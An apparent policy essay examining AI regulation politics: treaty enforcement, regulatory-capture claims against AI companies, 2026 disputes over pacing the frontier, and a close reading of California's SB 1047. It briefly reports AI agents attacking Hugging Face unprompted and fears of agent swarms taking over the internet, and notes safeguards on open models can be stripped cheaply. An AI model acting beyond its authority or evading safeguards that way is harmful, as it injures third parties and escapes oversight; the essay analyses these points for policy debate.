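A treaty that only counted chips could therefore work for some years without affecting ordinary people. After that it would have to cover small companies, and eventually home computers. Thiel's line about keystrokes would then be almost literally true. Scher and colleagues say a halt might last for decades, so they need something like the right-hand column, which depends on the limits on research. Even those limits might fail, because AI now does a growing share of AI research, and a cheat could use the models the treaty leaves in service.

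### Which limits need a world power

Most of what AI safety advocates have asked for does not require a world government. California can make its companies publish safety plans without sending inspectors abroad, and companies can agree among themselves to slow down, though neither measure binds a laboratory in another country. A treaty lasting ten years or less, made while training still takes thousands of chips, would need inspectors in many countries, but it could follow the model of nuclear non-proliferation, including its unequal treatment of countries.

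The charge is right about a ban with no end date in a world where anyone can train a dangerous model cheaply, because enforcing the ban would take roughly the power Thiel describes. Supporters of the ban can answer that such a world would not survive without it. Both sides could be correct, and that possibility worried Bostrom in 2019.

How fast training gets cheaper is the most useful evidence, and anyone can follow it. If small groups keep matching last year's best models with a few dozen chips, a limited treaty could work only for a short time. It also matters whether engineers can build chips that let inspectors confirm no large model is being trained without revealing what else the chips are doing, since inspectors would then need to see much less. The United States and China could test the politics on a small scale by each opening one data centre to the other's inspectors. The test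 would support Thiel's fear if the inspectors demanded wider access every year, and count against it if they kept to what the two sides had agreed.

Thiel told Robinson that he isn't against treaties as such. He thinks people who don't believe in free trade should negotiate trade agreements, because they will hold out for better terms. By the same reasoning, someone who dreads world government would be a good negotiator of an AI treaty, and could insist on an expiry date, a right to leave and a short list of what inspectors may see.

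## Who gains from AI regulation

Whoever drafts a treaty or law on AI will need technical advice, and much of it will come from AI companies, which have a great deal of money at stake. Accelerationists therefore argue that the rules would mostly help the biggest AI companies by shutting out their competitors. This argument doesn't depend on fear of a world government or on how likely anyone thinks extinction is.

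### Baptists and bootleggers

In a 1983 article for the magazine Regulation, the economist Bruce Yandle described how people with moral motives and people with financial ones can support the same law. Some American states made liquor shops close on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought it wrong to sell alcohol on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, supported them because they had no legal competition that day. The two groups didn't have to meet, and a politician could defend the laws publicly on the Baptists' moral grounds while privately taking money from the bootleggers.

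The bootleggers in Yandle's story wanted a law that closed the shops on Sundays but left their own trade alone, and they did not want people to drink less. The text of the law would therefore have been better evidence of their influence than the speeches. The story holds whether or not Sunday drinking was harmful.

Andreessen applied the model to AI in the June 2023 essay that his firm, a16z, published. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could be disastrous. His bootleggers are heads of AI companies who would make more money if the law protected them from start-ups and from free, open models. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right, because the bootleggers are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. He also counts salaried safety researchers as probable bootleggers, since they are "paid to be doomers". But investors in AI start-ups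 also have a financial interest in the views they promote, so this test doesn't help much in deciding whom to believe.

Andreessen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks co-opted the law and are now "much, much larger". They are larger in dollars. JPMorgan Chase, the biggest, had assets of about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2008 and $3.9 trillion at the end of 2023, a rise of nearly 80%. But the American economy grew by almost 90% in dollars over the same period, so the bank shrank slightly relative to the economy. Andreessen would have a better case if he pointed out that new banks almost stopped opening after the crisis, although low interest rates were part of the reason.

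He could also cite a longer history. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that inventions from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then laws that entrench established firms. If that has happened so often, regulatory capture is a reasonable first guess about AI, and one can check it against what the companies have done.

### What the big companies have supported

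If a rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.02% of its revenue, while a start-up with $20 million pays half. The large company gains from the rule if the start-up closes and its customers bring the large company more than $10 million a year in extra profit. So if regulatory capture explains the push for AI rules, the large laboratories should be supporting the rules, spending money to get them passed, and resisting exemptions for small firms, and small firms should bear most of the burden.

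Andreessen had some reason to expect this in June 2023. A month earlier, Sam Altman had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models, and licensing is a classic way to keep out competitors. But when California's legislature took up two bills, most of the large companies were unenthusiastic.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for a weaker version, then leaned towards supporting it | Endorsed it |
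| OpenAI | Opposed it | Did not endorse it, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules |
| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Did not endorse it, but called it a positive step once it was law |

Elon Musk, who owned a rival laboratory, supported SB 1047. Andreessen's firm, which invests in small companies, opposed it, as did most of the big companies. SB 1047 and SB 53 also both spared small developers. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just over that line, the hypothetical $10 million rule would take 2% of revenue, not half. Opponents of SB 1047 argued, however, that start-ups would suffer indirectly if fewer companies released open models for them to build on.

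Anthropic is the exception. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about being both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later that the company had supported the exemption for smaller companies in California's SB 53, and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

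The exemption is good evidence against the simple version of the charge. A subtler version is that one large company can gain by making the other large companies do what it already does. Karpf (2026) makes this accusation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, saying Amodei has called for regulation "only of the sort that gives Anthropic a comparative advantage". The accusation doesn't fit SB 53 very well, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had also published safety frameworks before the law required them to, and catching up would have cost them little.

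Political spending fits the capture theory even less. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its largest backers were Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta put tens of millions more into groups of its own. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future's reported total was more than six times that donation. The fund says it wants one national standard, which could suit big companies very well, but that is different from the scheme Andreessen described.

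The charge is more convincing about Chinese models than about SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had lobbied for export controls on AI chips as well as transparency laws. A month later Sacks objected to calls to treat Chinese open models as tainted by stolen intellectual property. American start-ups build on these models, and he named Cursor and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines, which had both started from Kimi K2.5. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the label would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. Anthropic sells access to expensive closed models, so it would profit directly if its customers could not use cheap open ones.

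### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and some sceptics think AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then replied in public that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A company would be unlikely to advertise that shortly before a share sale.

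Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, as Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because studying the risks with the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could infect and take over much of the internet, doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

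Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but Amodei said parts of the second would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver.

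Trump rejected the idea on 13 September at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*) and said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he added that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed the chief executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving. Both criticisms could be true, but they need different evidence.

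Sacks had by then left the White House post and was co-chairing the president's council of science advisers. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, and to stop asking for anything in return. He said they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", a line that The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) took up. In an interview summarised in *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, he called the two companies a duopoly and said that safe products were their basic responsibility, not something to trade for exemptions from antitrust law or liability.

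Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline AI companies. She points out that Europe's strict liability rules were due to start on 9 December, so Sacks was recommending an approach the EU had already chosen. Liability still has the weakness it had when Hanson and More proposed it in 2023, which is that a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

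### Whether the companies could slow down alone

Sacks was right that no law forbids a company from slowing down by itself. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals, which is why Amodei wanted an agreement. The legal worry about an agreement was also real. By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the consumers built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's about not waiting for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers, who might get worse models for their money.

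A lawsuit doesn't show that an agreement would be illegal, since anyone can file one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks without an exemption. The companies could probably share safety test results with little legal risk, but an agreement on how fast to improve their products is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

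Such an agreement could also save them money. Training new models is one of their largest expenses, and if all the leaders trained less, each could spend less without losing customers to the others. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The gain would last only while outsiders stayed behind, so the companies would also want somebody to hold back Chinese developers. Amodei proposed that too, and LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists his measures as export controls on chips, tighter security at American laboratories and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one.

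Amodei could have proposed this package out of self-interest, as a cynic would expect, or because he sincerely fears both runaway AI and a Chinese victory. Someone with those fears would see little point in slowing down if a less careful rival takes the lead. To distinguish these motives, we need cases where acting on those fears would conflict with making a profit.

His second essay, published on 30 November, has a few. In it Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law with five parts:

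- assessments of risk
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- pacing of the frontier in general

Amodei wants the federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and he says that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. A company that wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would instead ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield anyone who complied with the federal one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's passages on both points and strongly agrees with them. Amodei's position answers Sacks on liability but not on antitrust.

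Anthropic's voluntary steps are more mixed. It delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved staff to security work, where they found and fixed over 18,000 problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, though Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. If a company would otherwise produce a new model every 120 days, and nothing useful happened during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and 60 to 90 days by 50–75%. The true effects would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model.

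The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had since dipped below the initial offering price of $83. Sacks could cite the 14-day wait as proof that a company can act without the government. Amodei could reply that the missing 46 to 76 days prove a company can't do enough on its own. I think Amodei has the stronger argument, provided the longer wait is worth having.

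The White House also moved somewhat after September. Amodei writes that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps like embedded evaluators across the industry, and he praises it for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators will restrain anyone unless the law requires them. The government put supervisors in banks, the precedent Amodei cites. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators, given that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, he argues, they will soon apply to work for the company. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

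Karpf and Sacks both accuse Anthropic of proposing policies that suit it, but Sacks wants less regulation, while Karpf wants the government to write and enforce the rules without letting the industry shape them.

### Scott Alexander's three arguments

In October, Alexander (2026) replied to several cynical theories about AI companies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. One is that companies warn of extinction to make their AI seem capable enough for office work. Another is that they want to distract newspapers from plagiarism and water use. The most popular is that they seek regulatory capture. Alexander thinks all of these theories are clearly false.

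He argues first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both now warn the public. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried. Other people gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and Coxon probably gave up more.

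People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, so the true share could be lower than half. Hinton also worked at Google until 2023, so he is an example of someone who left a big company rather than someone who was never affiliated with one. Even with these small corrections, too many people who own no shares in an AI company have this fear for such a company to have invented it.

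Alexander's second argument is that the heads of the companies worried about AI before they founded them. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, joined Yudkowsky and others in a long discussion of how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped rival organisations would cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories working with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how this would help them raise money and win. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

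This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to raise a share price, since he was hoping for cooperation between laboratories four years before he had a company of his own. It is weaker evidence that self-interest does not affect the details of the remedies he favors, because someone can hold the same fear for thirteen years and still, once he owns a large part of a company, prefer whichever remedy costs it least.

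The third argument is that such plots would be incredibly stupid. September's events give this some support. The warnings drew an antitrust suit against the companies within about a week, and they gave Bernie Sanders his best line in favour of banning superintelligence, that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity. A tobacco company trying to sell more cigarettes would not tell a senator that its product might kill everybody. But Anthropic's share sale in November broke records. The warnings did not scare investors away and may have helped persuade some of them that the product was powerful, so such a plot might still have been profitable.

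### Who posted against the safety advocates

The same suspicion can apply to the critics. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) looked for the source of the attacks on safety advocates that followed Coxon's resignation. Johnston is not neutral, since he founded the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to take safety more seriously and that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025.

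Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is tied to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary, as well as attacks on METR, the group that evaluates Anthropic's models. Each line had existed for a while but became much more common just after the resignation.

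Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the administration. They included the political groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, as well as Andreessen's firm, the White House, and the *All-In* podcast, on which Sacks appears. Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and by a few on the left who regard fear of AI as industry hype. He grants that well-funded groups are also promoting fear of AI, and concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

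The study shows that people with money at stake did much of the posting in this sample. It can't show how much of the whole backlash they produced, because Johnston chose the accounts for being active in it, and people who are paid to post tend to be more active. The sudden rise doesn't show coordination either, because Coxon's thread had 173 million views by late September, and anybody with an opinion about AI was likely to post more that week. Evidence of coordination would be payments, or accounts using the same wording within minutes of each other. Running the same search on the safety advocates, whose posts surely rose as well, would also help.

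I would also remove the liability argument from the list of attacks. Hanson, More and Thierer were making it in 2023, and it is an ordinary policy position that a person can hold without disliking anyone.

Johnston's findings are still awkward for the theory of capture. If AI investors and OpenAI's president are paying for a campaign against regulation, the industry can't also be united in a plot to get itself regulated. Some companies and investors expect to gain from rules and others from their absence, and both groups have sincere allies. Many libertarians opposed AI regulation long before Leading the Future existed, and they are the fund's Baptists, sincere advocates whose cause also serves its donors' interests.

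### Belief, profit and truth

Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "Race to the Top", depends on belief and profit going together. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Safety thus helps Anthropic hire, and rivals copy it to compete. Mowshowitz, who is more afraid of AI than Amodei, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and so makes its rivals hurry too, and that its "top" is still woefully inadequate.

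Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but says his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Amodei could answer that a careful company needs money to stay ahead of careless ones. That may be true, but someone who began with a fear of AI and grew used to the money would tell himself the same thing, and might not realize he was rationalizing. Outsiders can best judge by what Anthropic does when safety is expensive. The evidence so far suggests that it will give up six weeks of training but not 60 days between models.

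Who gains from regulation doesn't bear directly on whether AI is dangerous. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and an expert warns you about it. If honest experts would give such a warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, your estimate should rise to about 31%. If you think there is an even chance that this expert is a bootlegger who would have warned you in any case, your estimate should rise only to about 14%. If you are sure the expert is a bootlegger, it should stay at 10%. A selfish motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it can't make the warning evidence of safety. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from LeCun or Andreessen, who also have money in AI.

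Andreessen writes in his June 2023 essay that it isn't enough to impugn people's motives and that one should consider their arguments on the merits, but a few paragraphs later he compares those people to a cult.

Motives matter much more when judging the wording of a law. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal power plants to fit scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and eastern mining interests wanted power companies to keep buying their high-sulphur coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that the result cost far more than necessary and might even make the air worse in some places. The smoke was killing people regardless of who lobbied for the bill, but a legislator who knew about the mining interests had good reason to ask why it didn't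 simply limit sulphur emissions and let each plant decide how to meet the limit.

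## The libertarian case against California's SB 1047

SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier models, changed so much in the legislature that people arguing about it often had different versions in mind. Several of the best-known libertarian objections apply to the first version but not the last.

SB 1047's author, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, was hard to present as an enemy of growth. He is known for trying to get more housing built, and Dean Ball, one of his most persistent critics, liked him for it. The week the bill was introduced, Ball, who was a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center for much of the debate, attacked it in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. Others attacked the bill's backers, and From the New World's *Block SB 1047* called the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill, "an extremist organization".

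### What the bill required

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by retraining ("fine-tuning") a covered model, if the retraining used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold, other than to adjust it for inflation.

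The bill was about "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes an AI commits largely unsupervised, and anything comparably grave. A developer had to:

- secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan before training began
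- test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm before releasing it
- hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours

Under SB 1047, nobody needed the state's permission to train or release a model, and only the attorney general could sue to enforce the bill's duties. The main penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

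Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a generally careful guide to the dispute, reports that the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had happened. The bill's text allowed suits in more cases. Its main penalty required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the harm did not have to be "critical", and the attorney general could apparently seek an injunction against any violation.

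The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dated 16 April was considerably harsher.

| | April text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance by cheaper means | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million |
| Standard | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or take on the full duties | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms |
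| False statements | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division, which could charge fees | An existing agency with a nine-member board |

Ball complained that the early bill would catch start-ups, and he was right. The April text covered any model that performed like one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months. If that continued, about 4 × 10^24 operations would be enough three years later, and computing that had cost $100 million would cost about $4 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

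By June Wiener had added the $100 million floor, which solved this problem but created a smaller one. In a letter published that month by the International Center for Law & Economics, a coalition pointed out that computing keeps getting cheaper. One company might spend $110 million on a model and be covered by the law, while a rival that trained the same model a few months later for $95 million would not be. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it amounts to saying that the bill covered too few companies, which is an odd objection for libertarians, who generally want less regulation.

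### The "limited duty exemption"

Adam Thierer, an advocate of permissionless innovation, signed the June letter, along with analysts from the Abundance Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. They objected first that the bill wrote the precautionary principle into law as a "limited duty exemption". They said this would make developers guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models.

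The signers had the exemption backwards. In February, Wiener's bill required developers to determine before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination", that is, whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. In April he renamed this the limited duty exemption and made it optional. Developers who claimed it were exempt from most of the bill's duties, but others could still train their models if they had a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and if there was no unreasonable risk. Ball had been more accurate in February, when he granted that models without a determination could exist, though "under the thumb of the State of California".

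The exemption was still badly designed. The California Chamber of Commerce called it a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model in order to test it. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, recommended abolishing the exemption. The committee agreed that the timing was confusing, but also thought that no model so large should be exempt. The legislature removed the provision the letter had singled out, so every covered developer now had the full set of duties.

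Wiener also softened the safety standard, from "reasonably exclude" to "reasonable assurance" and then, in August, to "reasonable care". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and that nobody would have to "prove" anything. This seems right. A drug company must wait for a regulator's approval. Under the final text, a developer would have made its own decision, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the developer was careless.

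Libertarians could still object that nobody knows what reasonable care means for a catastrophe. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by how much the precaution lowers its probability. For a harm of $500 million, a precaution that lowers the probability by one percentage point is worth $5 million, and one that lowers it by one in a million is worth $500. Courts can apply this test to car brakes because there are records of crashes, but an AI developer could only guess which probability a jury would believe. Developers face that uncertainty even without the bill, however, because ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care. The bill at least listed what a court should consider, such as the quality of the safety plan and whether the developer had followed it.

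### Perjury

Early versions of the bill required developers to certify their claims to the state under penalty of perjury. In February Ball wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety "would be guilty of a felony". In an email that Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had had to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

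Ball was mistaken about perjury. In California, Brookings explains, a person commits perjury by willfully stating as true something they know to be false. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen's firm. Under the April text, a developer who mistakenly claimed the exemption still counted as compliant if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until they met the other duties. The executives at risk were those who certified a model as harmless while hiding a test result that showed otherwise. Most libertarians think the state should punish fraud, so they had little reason to object to this provision.

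A more modest version of Ball's argument is that an ambitious prosecutor can investigate an honest person, and an investigation is expensive and frightening even if it finds nothing. The August amendments met this objection by removing the criminal penalties.

### The attack on the wastewater plant

Ball's best-known example concerns a hacker who writes poor English and wants to break into a city's wastewater plant. He tells a chatbot that he is the plant's IT director and needs the staff to reset their passwords. The chatbot writes a polite, professional email, and the hacker adds a malicious link. Ball tried the request on GPT-4, which wrote the email. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes a newspaper version of the example, in which Ball warned that the chatbot's developer might face a perjury investigation and compared this to prosecuting Ford because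 a bank robber drove a Mustang.

The hacker is a criminal under any version of the bill, because breaking into computers was already illegal. Suppose the developer's model is large enough for the bill to apply, though GPT-4 probably wasn't.

Under the April text, a hazardous capability had to enable at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks, and that damage had to be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. A bilingual friend or a much smaller chatbot could have written that email. So the developer would probably have been truthful in certifying the model as safe, and the attorney general would have had little to sue over. But the developer also had to rule out that the model "may come close" to a hazardous capability, and that phrase was vague enough for a determined prosecutor to try to sue anyway.

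The final text exposed the developer to much less legal risk. A cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out or gave "precise instructions" for it, and a model that writes a request to reset a password does neither. The text also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Ordinary negligence law would probably have given the same result. In California, people are generally liable for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. The city could sue the hacker if anyone could find him, and residents might sue the plant's operator for letting one stolen password give access to everything. A claim against the developer would probably fail, because nobody can reasonably expect a chatbot to refuse to write routine office email.

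The result changes if the developer skips the tests for hacking ability and the chatbot then breaks into the plant by itself, doing $600 million of damage. Under the April text, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, and a certificate the developer knew to be false would have been perjury. Under the final text, the penalty for a model that cost $100 million would have been at most $10 million, less than 2% of the damage, though the attorney general could also have sought damages.

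The victims could also sue for their whole loss under negligence law, since the bill left other laws in force. They could do the same over a $1 million spill or against a small start-up, though SB 1047 would have covered neither. The bill mainly added a duty to run the tests before the accident.

### Whether to regulate models or misuse

In August, R Street, the technology think tank TechFreedom and six other groups asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047. In their letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), they acknowledged that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but objected that it still "regulates model development instead of misuse". They wanted laws that held bad actors directly responsible.

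No amendment could have met this objection, because regulating development was the point of the bill. Punishing the person who misuses a tool works well when that person fears prison and can do only limited damage. It works less well against mass murder. Japan hanged thirteen members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult in 2018, 23 years after the cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers may build dangerous systems unsafely and the law restricts only their use, there is "no way to enforce that on users let alone on the systems themselves". Sometimes there is also no misuser to punish, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to.

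The signers also called the harms "entirely theoretical", which was accurate in the narrow sense that no one had used an AI model to cause mass casualties. But they supported the claim with research concluding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills", and that conclusion has held up poorly.

Eight Californian members of Congress had made a similar complaint, and Wiener (2024) replied to one of them in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that the bill was about new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid or the banks, not *Terminator*, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named biological and chemical weapons as a potential threat from their models. In September 2026, Mission Local recalled that the members of Congress had called the bill's concerns "hypothetical", and contrasted this with the Hugging Face attack.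 The attack shows that AI agents can do unauthorised harm, but it was nowhere near a mass-casualty event, so it does not establish the larger risk that Wiener's critics disputed.

Holding developers responsible for misuse also gives them a reason to monitor their users, and the veto letter quotes the members of Congress on the threat to privacy. Neither coalition letter mentions the bill's clearest surveillance provision, which would have required cloud companies to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request. Libertarians had good reason to dislike this, although it would have affected only customers with roughly $100 million to spend on computing.

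### Open models

Ball wrote in February that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", meaning models that anyone can download and modify. By May, according to an AHI summary, he was saying no current model would be illegal but future ones near the frontier would be. The June letter predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out".

The most common complaint was that developers couldn't comply with the shutdown rule, because they can't switch off a model running on a stranger's computer. The trade association NetChoice warned that competitors could shut down one another's work, though neither the April text nor the final one allowed this. Wiener insisted that developers only had to be able to shut down copies in their possession. The June wording was less clear than he claimed, since it limited the rule to copies "controlled by a developer" in one line but omitted that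 limit in another. The August amendments added the missing words, which resolved the complaint.

They did much less about the risk that someone would remove a model's safeguards. Brookings notes that committed people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The Assembly committee had noticed a related problem, which was that the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else's fine-tuning used nearly a third of the computation that a covered model needed. But a model's behaviour can start to change after training on about 200,000 tokens, or pieces of text. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion, about 65 million times as many.

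A company that wanted to release a powerful open model would therefore have had to assume that someone would remove its safeguards, and ask whether releasing it was still reasonable. It would be reasonable for a model with no dangerous abilities, but probably not for one that could help people make a biological weapon, and the company would have had to keep that model closed. Ball was right that the bill could end the open release of frontier models if they became that dangerous. Safety researchers do need open models to study, as the June letter's signers replied, but they can study slightly older ones, and a company can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

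The final wording on this point was also careless. A fine-tuned copy counted as a "derivative" of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which, read literally, excluded the $2.50 fine-tuning job. The drafters presumably meant the reverse, but a developer would have had to pay lawyers to argue about it. The veto letter's signers complained of ambiguity but cited a weaker example, the difficulty of finding an "average market price" for cloud computing.

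### One state and the nation

In February, Ball could not tell whether the bill would apply only to companies developing models in California or to any model distributed there. If the latter, he thought it would probably end America's leadership in AI. Wiener later confirmed that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it trained its models. The amendments did not change this.

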